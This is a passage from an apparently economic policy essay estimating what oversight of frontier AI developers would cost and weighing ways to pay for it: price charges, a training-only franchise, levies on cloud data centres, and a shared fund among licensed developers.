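A rough estimate of oversight costs can start with the hypothetical provider's full staff budget, $375 million a quarter, and the cost of automated monitoring. OpenAI has said such monitoring costs about 20% as much as the computing it covers. At that rate, monitoring half of the $9.9 billion of computing that Anthropic paid for in the third quarter would cost almost $1 billion, and monitoring all of it would cost almost $2 billion.

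The table shows how much each budget would add to prices if customers bought the same amount as before. The last column applies the same dollar budgets to OpenAI's smaller revenue, because OpenAI's monitoring needs aren't public.

| Oversight paid for | Cost per quarter | Price rise at Anthropic | Price rise at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff only | $0.38 billion | 2.2% | 5.6% |
| Staff, and monitoring of half the computing | $1.36 billion | 8.0% | 20% |
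| Staff, and monitoring of all the computing | $2.35 billion | 14% | 35% |

These figures leave out the cost of secure data centres and delays, and they count some oversight that the companies already pay for. The range of 2% to 14% is still useful for Anthropic, because even 14% is small compared with the price gaps between closed and open models.

Customers would buy less at higher prices, and shelter from competition would affect how much less. Demirer and colleagues estimate that when one supplier raises its price for a model by 1%, use of the model through that supplier falls by slightly more than 1% in the short run. Their best evidence comes from companies that sell the same model, so it probably exaggerates how quickly customers would leave a unique one. But if Anthropic's customers were that sensitive, an 8% price rise would bring in no extra revenue. The company would save perhaps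 $185 million by serving fewer queries, far less than the $1.36 billion it needed.

Under a franchise, customers could respond to higher prices only by using less AI, not by switching developers, so demand would probably fall less. If each 1% price increase reduced use by 0.3%, an invented figure, Anthropic could raise the full $1.36 billion for oversight by increasing its prices about 11%. So a franchise could pay for a good deal of oversight at a developer that roughly breaks even. At OpenAI, the oversight charge would come on top of a much larger price increase to cover existing losses.

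Oversight can also reduce revenue directly. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found violating its usage policies, according to Nolan's report on the first filing. On nine-month revenue of $33.2 billion, that share comes to $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Stricter screening would eliminate some of this revenue, and other customers' prices would have to rise to make up the difference.

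### A franchise for training only

A government could limit the monopoly to frontier training, where fixed costs are highest. One company or public-private project would train the largest models and license them to competing businesses, which would run them for customers. Such competition is realistic. The number of companies selling access to models on OpenRouter rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 a year later, mostly because newcomers began hosting open-weight models.

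A monopoly that trained frontier models and licensed them to other businesses would reduce duplicated training and put the most dangerous experiments in one place. The regulator would set a licence fee instead of thousands of retail prices, and the fee could cover the cost of testing and containment. The businesses that ran the models would still need monitoring rules, since a business that skipped monitoring could charge less.

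*Domestic frontier AI regulation* expects its proposed project to reduce the number of frontier efforts from perhaps four to perhaps one, and accepts that the project would be more bureaucratic than private development. If oversight of that project failed, customers would have no equally capable model to switch to. They would also still need protection from high licence fees, because the project could charge the businesses that license its model as much as they could afford.

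### Regulated cloud companies

Data centres look more like ordinary utilities than models do. They are large, use a lot of electricity and can't quickly move abroad. They also have a conventional rate base, although Tully reports that chips and other equipment make up about 80% of a data centre's cost, and much of that will wear out long before the building does.

A regulator could require cloud companies to provide isolated networks and shutdown systems and let them recover the cost through their rental prices. It could also add a levy. Anthropic, for example, has promised to spend about $70 billion on computing and infrastructure in the year from October 2026. A 2% levy on that spending would raise $1.4 billion, nearly as much as the hypothetical provider spends on oversight staff. The levy would also cover research models that a developer never sells, which a charge on customers' bills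 might miss.

The levy would have to apply to all large clusters of AI chips to cover Anthropic's dedicated data centres as well. The cloud companies would also have to follow the equal-access rules that Narechania and Sitaraman recommend, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft have a stake in some of the developers they serve.

### A few licensed developers

The smallest change to the market would be to license every frontier developer that meets the same oversight standard and let them keep competing. Each would have to add a charge to its prices, so none could gain customers by leaving it out. Anthropic would probably find this easier to accept than slowing down alone. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company has said it will bring in outside evaluators on its own but wants other measures to pace development to apply across the industry.

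The main difficulty is that the same oversight costs a small developer a larger share of its revenue. If Anthropic and OpenAI each had to spend $375 million a quarter on staff, Anthropic could cover it by charging its customers 2.2%, while OpenAI would need to charge 5.6%. A shared fund could instead charge both companies' customers 3.2%. Based on the revenue figures above, Anthropic's customers would contribute about $538 million and OpenAI's about $212 million, and the fund would pay each company $375 million.

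Anthropic's customers would therefore pay about $163 million a quarter toward oversight at a competitor. They might reasonably object, although safer models benefit outsiders whichever company builds them. The fund should repay only approved spending, or a struggling developer could use the money to stay in business.

*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) models how concentrated markets produce larger profits that a government can use for public purposes. Licensing several firms instead of one would give up most of that advantage, even if the firms were few. The paper warns that this doesn't make monopoly better for the public. A common charge on sales would also avoid the loss, because it doesn't depend on developers earning monopoly profits.

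Under licensing, the regulator would still have to deal with foreign and downloaded models, but a 3.2% charge gives customers much less reason to look for them than a monopoly price would. The regulator would have to define approved oversight, check that each developer carried it out, and keep unlicensed frontier models off the market. It wouldn't have to estimate the cost of training, choose a fair return or decide what a token is worth.
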